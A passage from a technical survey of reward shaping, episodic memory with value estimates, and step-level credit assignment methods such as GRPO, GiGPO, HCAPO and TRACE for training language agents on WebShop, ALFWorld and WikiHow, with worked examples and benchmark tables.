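
The discounted extra rewards add up to zero, so the return at the first step is still 0.729. But the agent now gets its first positive reward for opening the item, two steps before the purchase.

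The requirement that final states have zero potential is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings, worth 0 and 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10 respectively, the shaped rewards for reaching them are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worthless ending whenever γ is above about 0.1. Running out of steps also counts as an ending. If a WebShop episode stops after the fifteenth action with the agent on an item page, the designer has to treat that page's potential as zero, even though it was 0.1 earlier in the episode.

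### Choosing a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the value of each state under the best policy as the potential. This would make learning easy, but *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that the suggestion is circular, because finding those values means solving the task first. Designers therefore need a rougher estimate. In one of the 1999 experiments, which Klassen describes, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order. The potential was the negative of the estimated number of steps remaining, based on how many flags the agent had collected.

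The 1999 theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state. A shopping agent sees only part of it, so the potential has to be defined on the agent's history instead. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), this preserves the best actions when the potential is bounded and is zero at the end of the episode, and the shaping uses the same discount factor as the return.

A potential defined on histories can count progress that the current screen doesn't show. One task in *AppBuddy* is to set two alarms, and the screen for a new alarm doesn't show whether the first one exists. In a shopping task, such a potential could stay high once the agent has found a suitable item, so the agent could go back to the search results to compare products without a penalty.

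### Paying for each stage once

A simpler way to stop the loop is to give each bonus only once per episode, as AppBuddy does. WikiHow's stage rewards follow the same idea. However, one-time rewards can still change which policy is best.

Suppose a task has three stages, each with a reward of 1. A cautious plan always completes two stages but never the third. A riskier plan completes all three 60% of the time and otherwise completes none. The cautious plan returns 2, while the riskier plan returns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, so an agent that maximizes expected reward chooses the cautious plan, even though it never completes the task.

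Potential-based shaping avoids this. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, the potential is the number of completed stages, and γ = 1. The cautious agent receives 1 for each of its two stages, but it loses 2 when the episode ends, because the final potential is zero.

| Plan | Success rate | Return with one-time stage rewards | Return with a success reward and a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0% | 2 | 0 |
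| Risky | 60% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

By the theorem, adding a potential-based reward doesn't change which plans are best under the reward the designer started with. If the designer started with the stage rewards as the task reward, the agent will still prefer the cautious plan.

Making the stage rewards small also helps, up to a point. If the last stage gives a reward of 1 and the first two give b each, the cautious plan returns 2b and the risky plan returns 0.6 × (1 + 2b). The risky plan is better when b is below 0.75. If the risky plan succeeded only 10% of the time, b would have to be below about 0.06.

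AppBuddy is early evidence that one-time rewards can make a large difference despite this risk. The researchers trained small neural networks on 12 tasks in four apps, with three levels of difficulty in each app. In the longest task, which takes at least 13 steps, the agent must create a group, add a member and enter an expense in an app for splitting expenses. Nine of the tasks had intermediate rewards for actions such as reaching the right screen or typing the right name. After each training update, the researchers tested the agent in 100 episodes of up to 25 steps.

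Without intermediate rewards, the success rate was zero in most of the tasks, and the researchers concluded that their training method needed these rewards to solve most of them. The rewards are given for steps on the way to success, so the agent rarely has to choose between earning one and completing the task. In a footnote, the researchers report that potential-based shaping gave worse results, but they give no numbers or explanation.

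### The best policy and the learned policy

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but a limited training run may not find that policy. Eric Wiewiora later proved that, for several learning algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect on every update as starting with different Q values. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, but a bad one starts the agent with wrong estimates that it may not correct before training ends.

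Some training methods, such as GRPO, cancel the effect of the potential. If γ = 1 and the final potential is zero, the extra rewards in every attempt at a task add up to the same constant, −Φ(s_0). Subtracting the group's average removes this constant, so the agent learns exactly what it would have learned without shaping. A potential can help only if the method gives credit to steps separately. This may be one reason why many recent experiments with language agents use extra rewards that don't cancel, and so give up the guarantee.

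*HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the guarantee for a system that controls the software around a language model, but its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the final result.

### Progress estimates from language models

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose asking a language model to score the agent's progress towards its current subgoal from 0 to 1 and using the score as the potential. They tested four potentials on a problem with three states. One was deliberately misleading, with values 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward, but the best policy stayed the same. They claim no improvement on any benchmark.

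The method has a problem that this test could not reveal, because the test had no changing subgoals. The algorithm scores both ends of a step under the same subgoal. When the agent completes a subgoal, the state it reaches scores close to 1 under the old subgoal, but the next step scores that same state close to 0 under the new one. The two scores no longer cancel, so the agent keeps a reward of about 1. This amounts to a one-time stage reward, which can change the best policy.

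Scores from language models have worked better in larger experiments without the guarantee. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide web tasks into subgoals and check which ones an agent had completed. The researchers then trained a second model to estimate progress, from 0 to 1, from the agent's past actions and the current page. At each step, the agent earned a fraction α of the increase in estimated progress as a reward.

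A 12-billion-parameter model trained with this method, called MiRA, completed 43.0% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, compared with 38.8% for WebRL, the best earlier open model. Part of this difference may come from other changes in training. An earlier paper on the method, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), isolates the effect of the progress reward by varying α. The success rate was 30.9% to 32.1% with α between 0 and 0.1, and peaked at 36.4% with α = 0.3. With much larger values, the agent pursued subgoals at the expense of the task.

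Wang, Gooding and colleagues state that the 1999 guarantee doesn't cover MiRA, partly because their formula leaves out γ. In the item-page example with γ = 0.9, a round trip would then earn 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 instead of 0. The subgoals are also imperfect predictors of success. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded, while 40% of all successful attempts missed at least one subgoal. An agent that pursues every subgoal may therefore do unnecessary work.

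In Self-Guide, the agent judges its own progress. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, had it write a short assessment before each action and label its progress as positive, neutral or negative. The agent reads the assessment before it acts, and the label can also count as a reward of 0.1, 0 or −0.1. These are the results on WebShop for a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

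| Use of the assessments | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| As advice only | 49.2% |
| As advice, and as a reward from the start | 39.7% |
| As advice, and as a reward from training step 40 onwards | 53.2% |
| The same, but with the reward fading out between steps 70 and 80 | 56.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the advice. Rewarding the labels from the start made the agent worse, presumably because its early judgments were poor. The researchers fade the reward out because it isn't potential-based and could pull the final policy away from the task. For example, if success is worth 1, an agent that labels all 15 of its steps as positive gets 1.5 without buying anything. The gain from fading was 3 points and may be due to chance.

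Rewards written as code can also help, but they are unreliable. In the key-and-door task of Wang, Tang and colleagues, the success rate was 2.3% without shaping, 58.3% with the language model's first draft of the reward function, and 97.6% after the model had revised it up to three times. In another grid world, where the agent has to get past lava, the first draft lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%.

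The size of intermediate rewards relative to the final one also matters. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a sales agent on conversations with simulated customers. Fixed rules rewarded or penalized each turn for features such as repetition and length, and a final reward depended on the sale and on compliance with regulations. They argue that when the two are simply added, large variations in the final reward mask the turn rewards. Scaling them separately before adding them gave a conversion rate of 24.44%, against 24.13% for a plain sum, a difference too small to establish whether separate scaling helps.

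### Penalties for invalid and repeated actions

Some researchers also penalize badly formatted actions, which the software can't read. Li and colleagues do so in both ALFWorld and WebShop. With a penalty of 0.1 and a reward of 10 for success, one such action lowers the expected reward as much as a one-percentage-point drop in the chance of success. Their reported results exclude the penalty.

This penalty isn't potential-based, but it should still be harmless. If the best policy never writes an unreadable action, the penalty doesn't lower its return and can only lower the returns of other policies, so the best policy stays the best. The same holds for any penalty on behaviour that the best policy never needs.

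Repetition is different, because an agent sometimes has good reason to revisit a page. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) subtracts one fortieth of the success reward whenever the agent receives an observation it has already seen in the episode. This penalty also applies to repeated invalid actions. ALFWorld answers every impossible command with "Nothing happens.", so the agent is penalized for each one after the first. WebShop ignores clicks on missing buttons and shows the same page again, which counts as a repeat.

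To isolate the effect, Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld for 100 steps, with the same settings and the same games:

| Measure, in familiar rooms | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Steps with a repeated observation | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Impossible commands per episode, after the first | 9.87 | 4.65 |

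In unfamiliar rooms, success rose from 34.4% to 52.3%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much of the gain would recur. A penalty of one tenth of the success reward made training unstable, and a penalty of one hundredth had no visible effect.

In WebShop, this penalty for revisiting pages can make the agent prefer buying a near miss to searching on again, even if only perfect purchases earn a reward. If searching on would take the agent back through four pages it has already seen, the penalty adds up to a tenth of the success reward. Searching on is then worthwhile only if the chance of a perfect purchase is above 10%.

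## Storing value estimates in a memory of past episodes

Most agents learn from rewards by changing the weights of a neural network, which takes many episodes and a lot of computation. An agent can also leave the language model unchanged and keep a written record of how well its past actions turned out. *Large Language Models Are Semi-Parametric Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents such an agent, called Rememberer, and tests it on WebShop and WikiHow.

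Rememberer's memory is a table. Each record holds a task, an observation, an action and an estimate of the action's Q value (its expected future reward). Before the agent acts, the software finds the two most similar situations in the memory and adds them to the prompt as examples. One example shows a page of search results for a citrus deodorant. It lists clicking on a suitable product under "Encouraged" with a value of 1.0, and clicking on an unsuitable one under "Discouraged" with a value of 0.0. The language model then writes its own "Encouraged" and "Discouraged" lists for the current page, with a guessed value for each action, and the agent takes the encouraged action with the highest value.

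These value estimates were numerically inaccurate. On WebShop, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, they were off by 0.417 on average, which is a large error since a constant guess of 0.5 could never be off by more than 0.5. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that the agent only needs to rank the actions correctly, but they did not measure how well it ranked them.

Similarity has two equally weighted parts, one for the task and one for the observation. On WebShop, the first compares the meaning of the two requests, and the second mostly checks whether the two pages are of the same type, such as search results or a product page. On WikiHow, the software compares the type of instruction and the sequence of elements on the screen. The screen comparison mattered more. Removing it lowered success on WikiHow from 93% to 87%, while success was 94% without the instruction comparison. An agent that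 has to open an article needs a different action on a results page than on a category page, even with the same instruction.

### The update rules

The simplest rule looks one step ahead. After the agent takes action a_t, receives reward r_t and sees the next observation o_(t+1), the software computes a new estimate:

Q' = r_t + γ max Q(o_(t+1), a)

The maximum is over the actions that the memory holds for the next observation in the same task, and any untried action counts as 0. If the memory has no record of the action yet, it stores Q'. Otherwise it combines the old and new estimates:

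Q ← (1 − α) Q + α Q', with α = 1/N

N is the number of estimates so far, so the stored value is their plain average. Rememberer uses γ = 1.

An n-step return adds up the next n rewards before it turns to a stored estimate:

Q' = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + … + γ^(n−1) r_(t+n−1) + γ^n max Q(o_(t+n), a)

If the n steps reach the end of the episode, the formula includes no stored estimate, and Q' equals the return. Most episodes in both environments end within five steps, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues used this full return in their main experiments.

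The choice of rule matters a lot when training is short. Take the four-step shirt purchase, which pays 1 at the end. Suppose the memory is empty at first, the agent repeats the same four actions in every episode, and the software updates the steps in the order in which they happened:

| Action | One-step, after episode 1 | One-step, after episode 2 | One-step, after episode 4 | Two-step, after episode 1 | Full return, after episode 1 |
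|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| Open an item | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 1 |
| Choose the option | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Buy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With one-step updates, only the purchase gets credit after the first episode. In the second, the software finds the stored value of 1 for buying, so choosing the option gets a new estimate of 1, which averages with the old 0 to give 0.5. The search gets its first credit in the fourth episode. The full return credits all four actions at once. (So would the one-step rule if the software worked backwards from the last step.)

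Rememberer went through its 10 training tasks at most three times each, so no task would reach a fourth episode. After the first round, it skipped the tasks it had already solved. With one-step updates in forward order, the search in a task solved at the first attempt would therefore keep a value of zero. The software lists actions with a value of zero as discouraged, so it would list the first three steps of a perfect episode that way. This follows from the published rules, but nobody has reported observing it.

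### What "without bootstrapping" means

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared the full return with the one-step rule, but their labels reverse normal usage. They call their full-return method "n-step bootstrapping" and the one-step rule "without bootstrapping". Bootstrapping normally means updating one estimate from another, as the one-step rule does when it uses the stored value of the next page. The full return uses no stored estimates, so it doesn't bootstrap.

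| | WebShop, full return | WebShop, one-step | WikiHow, full return | WikiHow, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate from the memory | 0.86 | 0.62 | 2.48 | 1.98 |
| Average training reward | 0.84 | 0.84 | 2.60 | 2.70 |
| Error | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Mean reward on test tasks | 0.66 | 0.67 | 2.63 | 2.54 |
| Success rate on test tasks | 37% | 36% | 93% | 89% |

To get the average estimate, the researchers added the reward earned before each observation in the memory to the highest stored value after it, then averaged the results. A small error is almost guaranteed for the full return, because the reward before a step plus the return after it is the total reward of the episode, so the memory is reproducing numbers that went into it. The comparison shows that one-step updates had not finished spreading the credit, but not that the memory can predict rewards on new tasks.

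The WikiHow error is about as large as we would expect if later rewards were slow to affect the estimates for earlier actions. In a successful three-stage episode with one step per stage, the one-step estimates of the total would be 1, 2 and 3, which average 2 instead of 3. The WebShop error is smaller than the shirt example suggests. If most early actions had stayed at zero, the average estimate would have been closer to 0.3 than to 0.62. The paper doesn't explain this difference.

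Better value estimates made no visible difference to the WebShop test results. On WikiHow, they coincided with a gain of about three tasks out of 70, based on one run of each version.

### Results on a small scale

Rememberer ran on a version of GPT-3.5. Its memory started with four records written by people for WebShop and two for WikiHow. Training on WebShop took only 74 updates, compared with 100,000 for the reinforcement learning agent of Yao and colleagues. Zhang, Chen and colleagues then tested it on 100 WebShop tasks and 70 WikiHow tasks:

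| Agent | WebShop score | WebShop success | WikiHow mean reward | WikiHow success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with two fixed examples | 0.55 | 29% | 2.58 | 90% |
| ReAct | 0.66 | 36% | not tested | not tested |
| Rememberer | 0.68 | 39% | 2.63 | 93% |

ReAct is a prompting method in which the model writes out some reasoning before it acts. Rememberer beats ReAct by three tasks in 100, and beats the plain model on WikiHow by two tasks in 70. These margins are averages over three or four runs, but the runs all used the same test tasks.

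In individual runs, ReAct's success rate varied between 30% and 42% depending on which examples it got, while Rememberer's stayed between 37% and 41%. With the examples that ReAct's creators had chosen, ReAct scored 42% and Rememberer 37%. So Rememberer's main advantage on WebShop was that it depended less on a good choice of examples.

Removing the discouraged actions had a larger effect than removing anything else the researchers tested. Success on WikiHow fell to 81%, below that of the model with fixed examples and no learned memory. When the memory holds no action good enough to encourage, the software suggests a random untried one, so the discouraged actions may be the only useful part of such an example.

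### Rewards in the prompt

On WikiHow, the prompt lists the agent's last five actions, its last reward and its total reward so far. On WebShop, the prompt lists only the last five actions, because there are no earlier rewards to show.

It is unclear how much the reward lines help, since new instructions already show the agent when it has completed a stage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did not test the WikiHow agent without these lines.

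The stored values give the agent a second kind of information about reward, and this kind is available in both environments. For example, a shopping agent can read that a certain click led to a reward of 1 in an earlier episode.

### How the advice depends on the reward

Zhang, Chen and colleagues did not try other reward definitions, so the points below are deductions from their rules, except where an experiment is mentioned.

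The method treats zero as a bad value, which makes sense on WebShop, where zero is the lowest reward. But if the checker gave 1 for success and −1 for failure, like the binary setting in MiniWoB, an action that leads to success half of the time would have an average value of 0, and the method could discourage it. With rewards of 1 and 0, the same action would have a value of 0.5. The change of scale doesn't affect which policy is best, but it changes the method's advice. It also changes how the one-step rule treats untried actions, which would look better than failed ones with rewards of 1 and −1 but equally bad with rewards of 1 and 0.

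Taking the highest stored value favours actions that happened to be lucky. Suppose two actions each lead to success half of the time, and the agent has tried each once. There is a 75% chance that at least one has a stored value of 1, so the higher value averages 0.75, although each action is worth 0.5. Using the full return keeps this error out of the updates, but the software still encourages whichever action has the highest stored value.

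The usual remedy is Double Q-learning, which keeps two separate tables of values, but it did not help in this case. On WikiHow, the error of the memory's average estimate rose from 0.12 to 0.43 after three rounds of training and was still 0.20 after six, because the values were now too low. Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain that two tables need more updates than one.

Partial credit can cause later prompts to encourage a mistake. If the agent buys WebShop's black-and-blue sneakers without choosing the colour, it earns 0.75, and the full return assigns that value to the search, the click on the item and the purchase. Unless the memory holds a better example, a later prompt may encourage the agent to buy a similar item without choosing an option. If only perfect purchases earned a reward, all three actions would have a value of zero and appear in the prompt as discouraged, even though the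 search was fine.

Rememberer has some protection against this. It retries unsolved tasks, and a perfect purchase on a later attempt would outrank the near miss. The prompt also shows the value of 0.75, so the model might infer that something was wrong. Still, in a longer training run on a sample of 20 test tasks, the average reward kept rising after the success rate had levelled off. The later training therefore raised partial credit without completing more tasks.

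WikiHow's stage rewards make failures easier to learn from. If an agent finds and opens the right article but never shares it, the search has a value of 2, opening the article has a value of 1, and everything after that has a value of 0, so the values show where the episode went wrong. On WebShop, by contrast, a purchase that earns no reward gives every action in the episode a value of 0. But WikiHow's values also depend on how many stages are left. Opening an article is worth 1 if the task ends there and 2 if the agent goes on to share it, so equally good actions can have different values in examples from different tasks.

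### Later agents that attach values to memories

More recent agents mostly attach a value to a whole stored experience instead of a single action. The value estimates how well the agent does when its prompt contains that experience. The software evaluates only the choice of which memories to retrieve, so it no longer has to divide the reward among the steps of an episode.

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2025) applies this idea to research questions that require web searches. Each stored case consists of a task, a plan and whether the plan worked. A small neural network estimates the probability that a given case will help with the current task, and the agent retrieves the cases with the highest estimates. The network learns directly from success or failure, without bootstrapping.

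Learned values added little to retrieval by similarity. After five rounds, accuracy was 85.44% with learned values, 84.85% with similarity alone and 84.47% with no cases. Accuracy without cases had risen from 78.65% in the first round, so most of the improvement over the five rounds did not come from the memory. In a separate comparison on the same collection of questions, Zhou and colleagues found a much larger benefit from cases, scoring 80.4 with them and 72.2 without, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of learned values.

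Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, store a task description, a summary of the attempt and a value. The software first selects memories of similar tasks and then ranks them by similarity and value, with equal weight. After the episode, it updates every memory that was in the prompt:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Values start at 0 and α is always 0.3, so three successes in a row raise a value to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.66. Unlike Rememberer's average, this estimate never converges to a fixed value. If a memory leads to success half of the time and rewards are 0 or 1, the paper's variance formula gives its value a long-run standard deviation of about 0.21.

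On ALFWorld, with GPT-5-mini, the agent completed 94.9% of its training tasks in the last of ten rounds. Retrieval by similarity reached 88.7%, and the model without a memory reached 77.7%. The agent's lead over retrieval by similarity was smaller on 140 new tasks, where it completed 97.9% against 95.0%, a difference of four tasks.

All memories in a prompt get the same reward, so a useless one can gain a high value by appearing alongside a good one. About 12% of the memories with the highest values came from failed attempts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues interpret these as useful near misses and give examples, but some may have gained their values only by appearing with good memories. They list the problem of dividing credit among memories as a limitation and warn that if a checker accepts failed work, the memories involved can quickly gain high values and spread the error to other tasks. Deleting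 those memories would undo the damage, whereas an error learned in a model's weights is harder to remove.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvo-Mem*, try to divide the credit among the retrieved memories. A language model rates each memory's contribution from 0 to 1, and the software multiplies the reward by this rating. In a successful episode, a memory rated 0.9 gets an immediate reward of 0.9 and one rated 0.1 gets 0.1. In an episode with no reward both get 0, so a good memory is treated the same as a bad one even if it didn't cause the failure. The agent beat the strongest alternative on all seven benchmarks, by up to 7.5 percentage points, but it also learns how to search its memory, so the gain doesn't come from the ratings alone.

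Credit can also go back to older memories. *MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) records which memories were in the prompt when the agent created a new one. If the new memory later helps the agent succeed, the older ones get a share of the credit, multiplied by γλ for each generation back. If γλ were 0.5, a memory's parents would get half of its update and its grandparents a quarter. The parameter λ comes from a standard method that blends n-step returns of different lengths, from one step to the full return. These records only show that a memory was in the prompt, not that it helped. Across five benchmarks, MemQ's average success on new tasks was 2.53 points higher than that of the best alternative.

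A memory can help an agent without storing value estimates. The agent in *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) stores past attempts and written tips and retrieves them by similarity. With GPT-4-Turbo, its success rate on WebShop was 20 points higher than ReAct's. Rememberer's lead over ReAct was only 3 points, though with a much weaker model. Rememberer's experiments did not include a version that retrieved the same examples but hid their values, so they don't show how much the values contributed.

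The language model's ability also limits what a memory can do. In *SLEA-RL*, Wang and Jiang (2026) report that MemRL with a 7-billion-parameter model completed 21.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 9.2% of WebShop tasks, while training the same model's weights with GRPO gave 77.6% and 66.1%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had themselves cautioned that a model with very few successes gives the memory too little to learn from.

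Wang and Jiang combine the two approaches by training the weights while the agent also collects written strategies and warnings. Their agent completed 76.3% of WebShop tasks when it retrieved advice at every step, as Rememberer does, and 72.0% when it retrieved advice once, at the start. The quality score of each piece of advice is the reward of the episode it came from. Strategies come from the best episodes whose reward is above a threshold, typically the median of the batch. If the reward includes partial credit and most of a batch does badly, a purchase with a reward of 0.75 can count as a success and supply a strategy for later episodes.

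## Crediting single steps by comparing whole episodes

Training that changes a language model's weights, instead of giving it a memory, usually needs an advantage for each action. These advantages can come from training a second model, called a value model, to predict the reward. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, doesn't need a value model. The agent attempts the same task several times, and GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline. This saves computer memory, because a value model is usually about as large as the language model. It also avoids having to train a model to predict the reward accurately at every token when only the last token receives one.

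### Scoring attempts against each other

The advantage of an attempt is

(its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the agent tries to buy the red shirt four times and only the first purchase is perfect, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failed one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so training makes the tokens from the first attempt more likely and those from the other three less likely.

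If all four attempts fail, the standard deviation is zero, so the software sets every advantage to zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. The same happens when every attempt succeeds, which is common for strong agents. With groups of eight attempts, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time succeeds on every attempt in 43% of groups.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes larger advantages. In a group of eight, a lone success gets an advantage of 2.65, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that very easy and very hard tasks can therefore have too much influence, and they offer a version without the division. The division can also magnify small penalties. Suppose all eight attempts fail and one loses 0.1 for an invalid action. If the software includes the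 penalty in the rewards it compares, that attempt gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, the same advantage they would get if they had succeeded.

### The same credit for every step

GRPO scores whole attempts, so it doesn't separate the good steps from the bad ones within an attempt. If the agent searches well and then buys the wrong size, the search gets the same −0.58 as the purchase. If it opens three irrelevant products before making a perfect purchase, training reinforces those steps too.

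This credit is noisy but correct on average. Suppose a precise search leads to success half the time and a vague one 10% of the time, and the agent uses each equally often. The average reward is then 0.3. Without the division, precise searches get an average advantage of 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 and vague ones get 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. Training therefore moves in the right direction, although it punishes half the precise searches. The errors are harder to average out in longer episodes. Zhang's survey of credit assignment cites a software engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns.

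In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) estimated how often credit is misplaced early in training on ALFWorld. About 22% of steps in failed attempts made progress towards the goal, and about 65% of steps in successful attempts did not.

### GiGPO: comparing actions taken from the same page

GiGPO, the method of Feng and colleagues, keeps GRPO's advantage and adds a second advantage for each step. To compute it, GiGPO finds identical states among all attempts at a task, such as the same page of search results. For each action the agent took in that state, it calculates the discounted return that followed and compares it with the average for the state.

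Feng and colleagues illustrate this with two WebShop attempts. In one, the agent opens the wrong item from the results page, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. In the other, it clicks through to the next page of results and never finds the product. They give only the resulting order of the three actions. With γ = 0.95, and assuming that the agent buys the right item immediately after opening it, the numbers are:

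| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | 0.95 | +0.81 |
| Open the wrong item | 0.86 | +0.60 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −1.41 |

The order is sensible, but opening the wrong item still earns a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it. Cheng and colleagues criticize GiGPO for this dependence on how each attempt ended. Their method merges all attempts into one map of states and measures the shortest known route from each state to success. In this example, the right item's page is one step from success and the wrong item's page is three, so opening the wrong item gets a negative advantage. A step in a failed attempt can also earn credit if it leads to a state from which another attempt succeeded.

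GiGPO needs no additional model or attempts, but it needs states to recur, which they usually do in small environments. According to *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), only 11.9% of steps in WebShop and 8.1% in ALFWorld had no match. In AppWorld, where agents work through the programming interfaces of apps, a state occurred only about twice on average.

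GiGPO also assumes that an agent's prospects are the same whenever it reaches the same state. But an agent is less likely to succeed from the same results page with two actions left than with ten, and it may go to the next page because it has already rejected everything on this one. Zhang points out that matching states in recorded attempts therefore establishes an action's effect only if nothing else that influenced the choice also influences the outcome.

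If every attempt fails, all the returns are zero and GiGPO, like GRPO, learns nothing from the group. GiGPO can still learn when every attempt succeeds, because discounting gives higher returns to actions that led to success sooner.

### HCAPO: scoring steps in hindsight

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the language model to decide which steps of a successful attempt mattered. Their method, HCAPO, works as follows:

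1. After the attempt, the software adds the successful outcome to the prompt for each step.
2. The model computes how probable the action it took would be, given that outcome. This becomes a score between 0 and 1.
3. The software divides each score by the attempt's average score and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2.
4. It multiplies this ratio by the discounted final reward, compares the product with the group's average, and adds the result to GRPO's advantage.

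If four actions score 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the average is 0.8. The second action's ratio is 0.63, which the limit raises to 0.8, and the others have a ratio of 1.13.

Under the theory behind HCAPO, an action's probability with knowledge of the outcome should be divided by its probability without that knowledge. HCAPO instead divides by the average score in the attempt. A routine click that the model would have predicted anyway can therefore score highly, even if knowing the outcome doesn't change its probability.

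The ratio multiplies the final reward, so in a failed attempt the product is zero at every step. HCAPO can shift credit between the steps of a successful attempt, but it doesn't credit a good search that preceded a bad purchase.

Scoring existing text is much faster than generating new text and took only 8.3% of the training time. Raising the weight of the extra term from 0 to 1 increased a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 72.8% to 87.0%. That term includes the discount as well as the hindsight scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much the scores alone contributed.

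Tan and colleagues also noticed that the model sometimes gave low scores to necessary preparations, such as walking to a cupboard. Averaging each step's value with that of the next step raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 91.4% to 96.9%, but made almost no difference to the smaller model.

### TRACE: measuring how predictable the answer becomes

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. It rewards turns that make the correct answer more probable according to a frozen copy of the model as it was before training.

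After each turn k, the frozen model reads the transcript so far and computes the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, ℓ_k. This number is at most zero, and it is closer to zero when the answer is easier to predict. The remaining gap is

d_k = −ℓ_k + 0.1

and the basic credit for the next turn is the logarithm of the ratio by which it shrinks the gap:

credit = log(d_k / d_(k+1))

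Here is an invented episode:

| Transcript so far | ℓ | Gap d | Credit for the latest turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −3.1 | 3.2 | |
| After a useful search | −1.5 | 1.6 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| After opening an irrelevant page | −1.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| After opening the key document | −0.3 | 0.4 | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |

The credits add up to log(3.2 / 0.4) ≈ 2.08, whatever happens in between, so the agent can't collect more by going back and forth. Potential-based shaping has the same property, but it also sets the final potential to zero. TRACE does not, so an agent that finds the evidence and then answers wrongly keeps its credit.

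A search may return only a list of links, with the evidence appearing when the agent opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore replace the basic credit with a weighted average over the current turn and the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. In the example, the useful search gets 0.65 and the irrelevant page gets 0.62, because the key document follows both. The averaging helps with delayed effects but blurs the difference between useful and useless turns. The last few turns also receive a share of the outcome advantage. The software multiplies the turn credit by 0.2 and adds it to GRPO's advantage.

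TRACE doesn't compare turn credits across the group, so unlike GiGPO and HCAPO, it can credit useful turns even when every attempt fails. But it requires a short correct answer that the trainers know in advance. Tao and colleagues did not test it on ALFWorld or WebShop, and it is not obvious what that answer would be in a shop where many products may be acceptable.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions with a fixed document collection, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2 before training, 30.0 after GRPO and 35.6 after TRACE. A larger model scored 8.4, 36.4 and 42.6. GiGPO did worse than GRPO on both models, with scores of 27.7 and 33.0.

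### Gains on ALFWorld and WebShop

The most widely used comparison involves two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model. These are the success rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |

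Tan and colleagues ran only the experiments in the last row. They copied the other two rows from Feng and colleagues, whose settings they also used. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is mostly too small to mean much, since the WebShop success rates of the 7-billion-parameter models had standard deviations of about 3 points. Both methods beat GRPO by much more on ALFWorld.

The same GRPO figures for the 7-billion-parameter model appear in the papers on SLEA-RL and SCALE discussed above, so several claims of improvement probably rest on one set of GRPO runs. GRPO did better in experiments by Li and colleagues, reaching about 71.6% on WebShop with models of both sizes, which is higher than GiGPO's and HCAPO's results for the smaller model. Differences in set-up may explain this, but the choice of baseline can matter as much as the method.

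Jung and colleagues trained all the methods they compared themselves, using the newer Qwen3.5 models:

| Method | ALFWorld, 2 billion | ALFWorld, 4 billion | WebShop, 2 billion | WebShop, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
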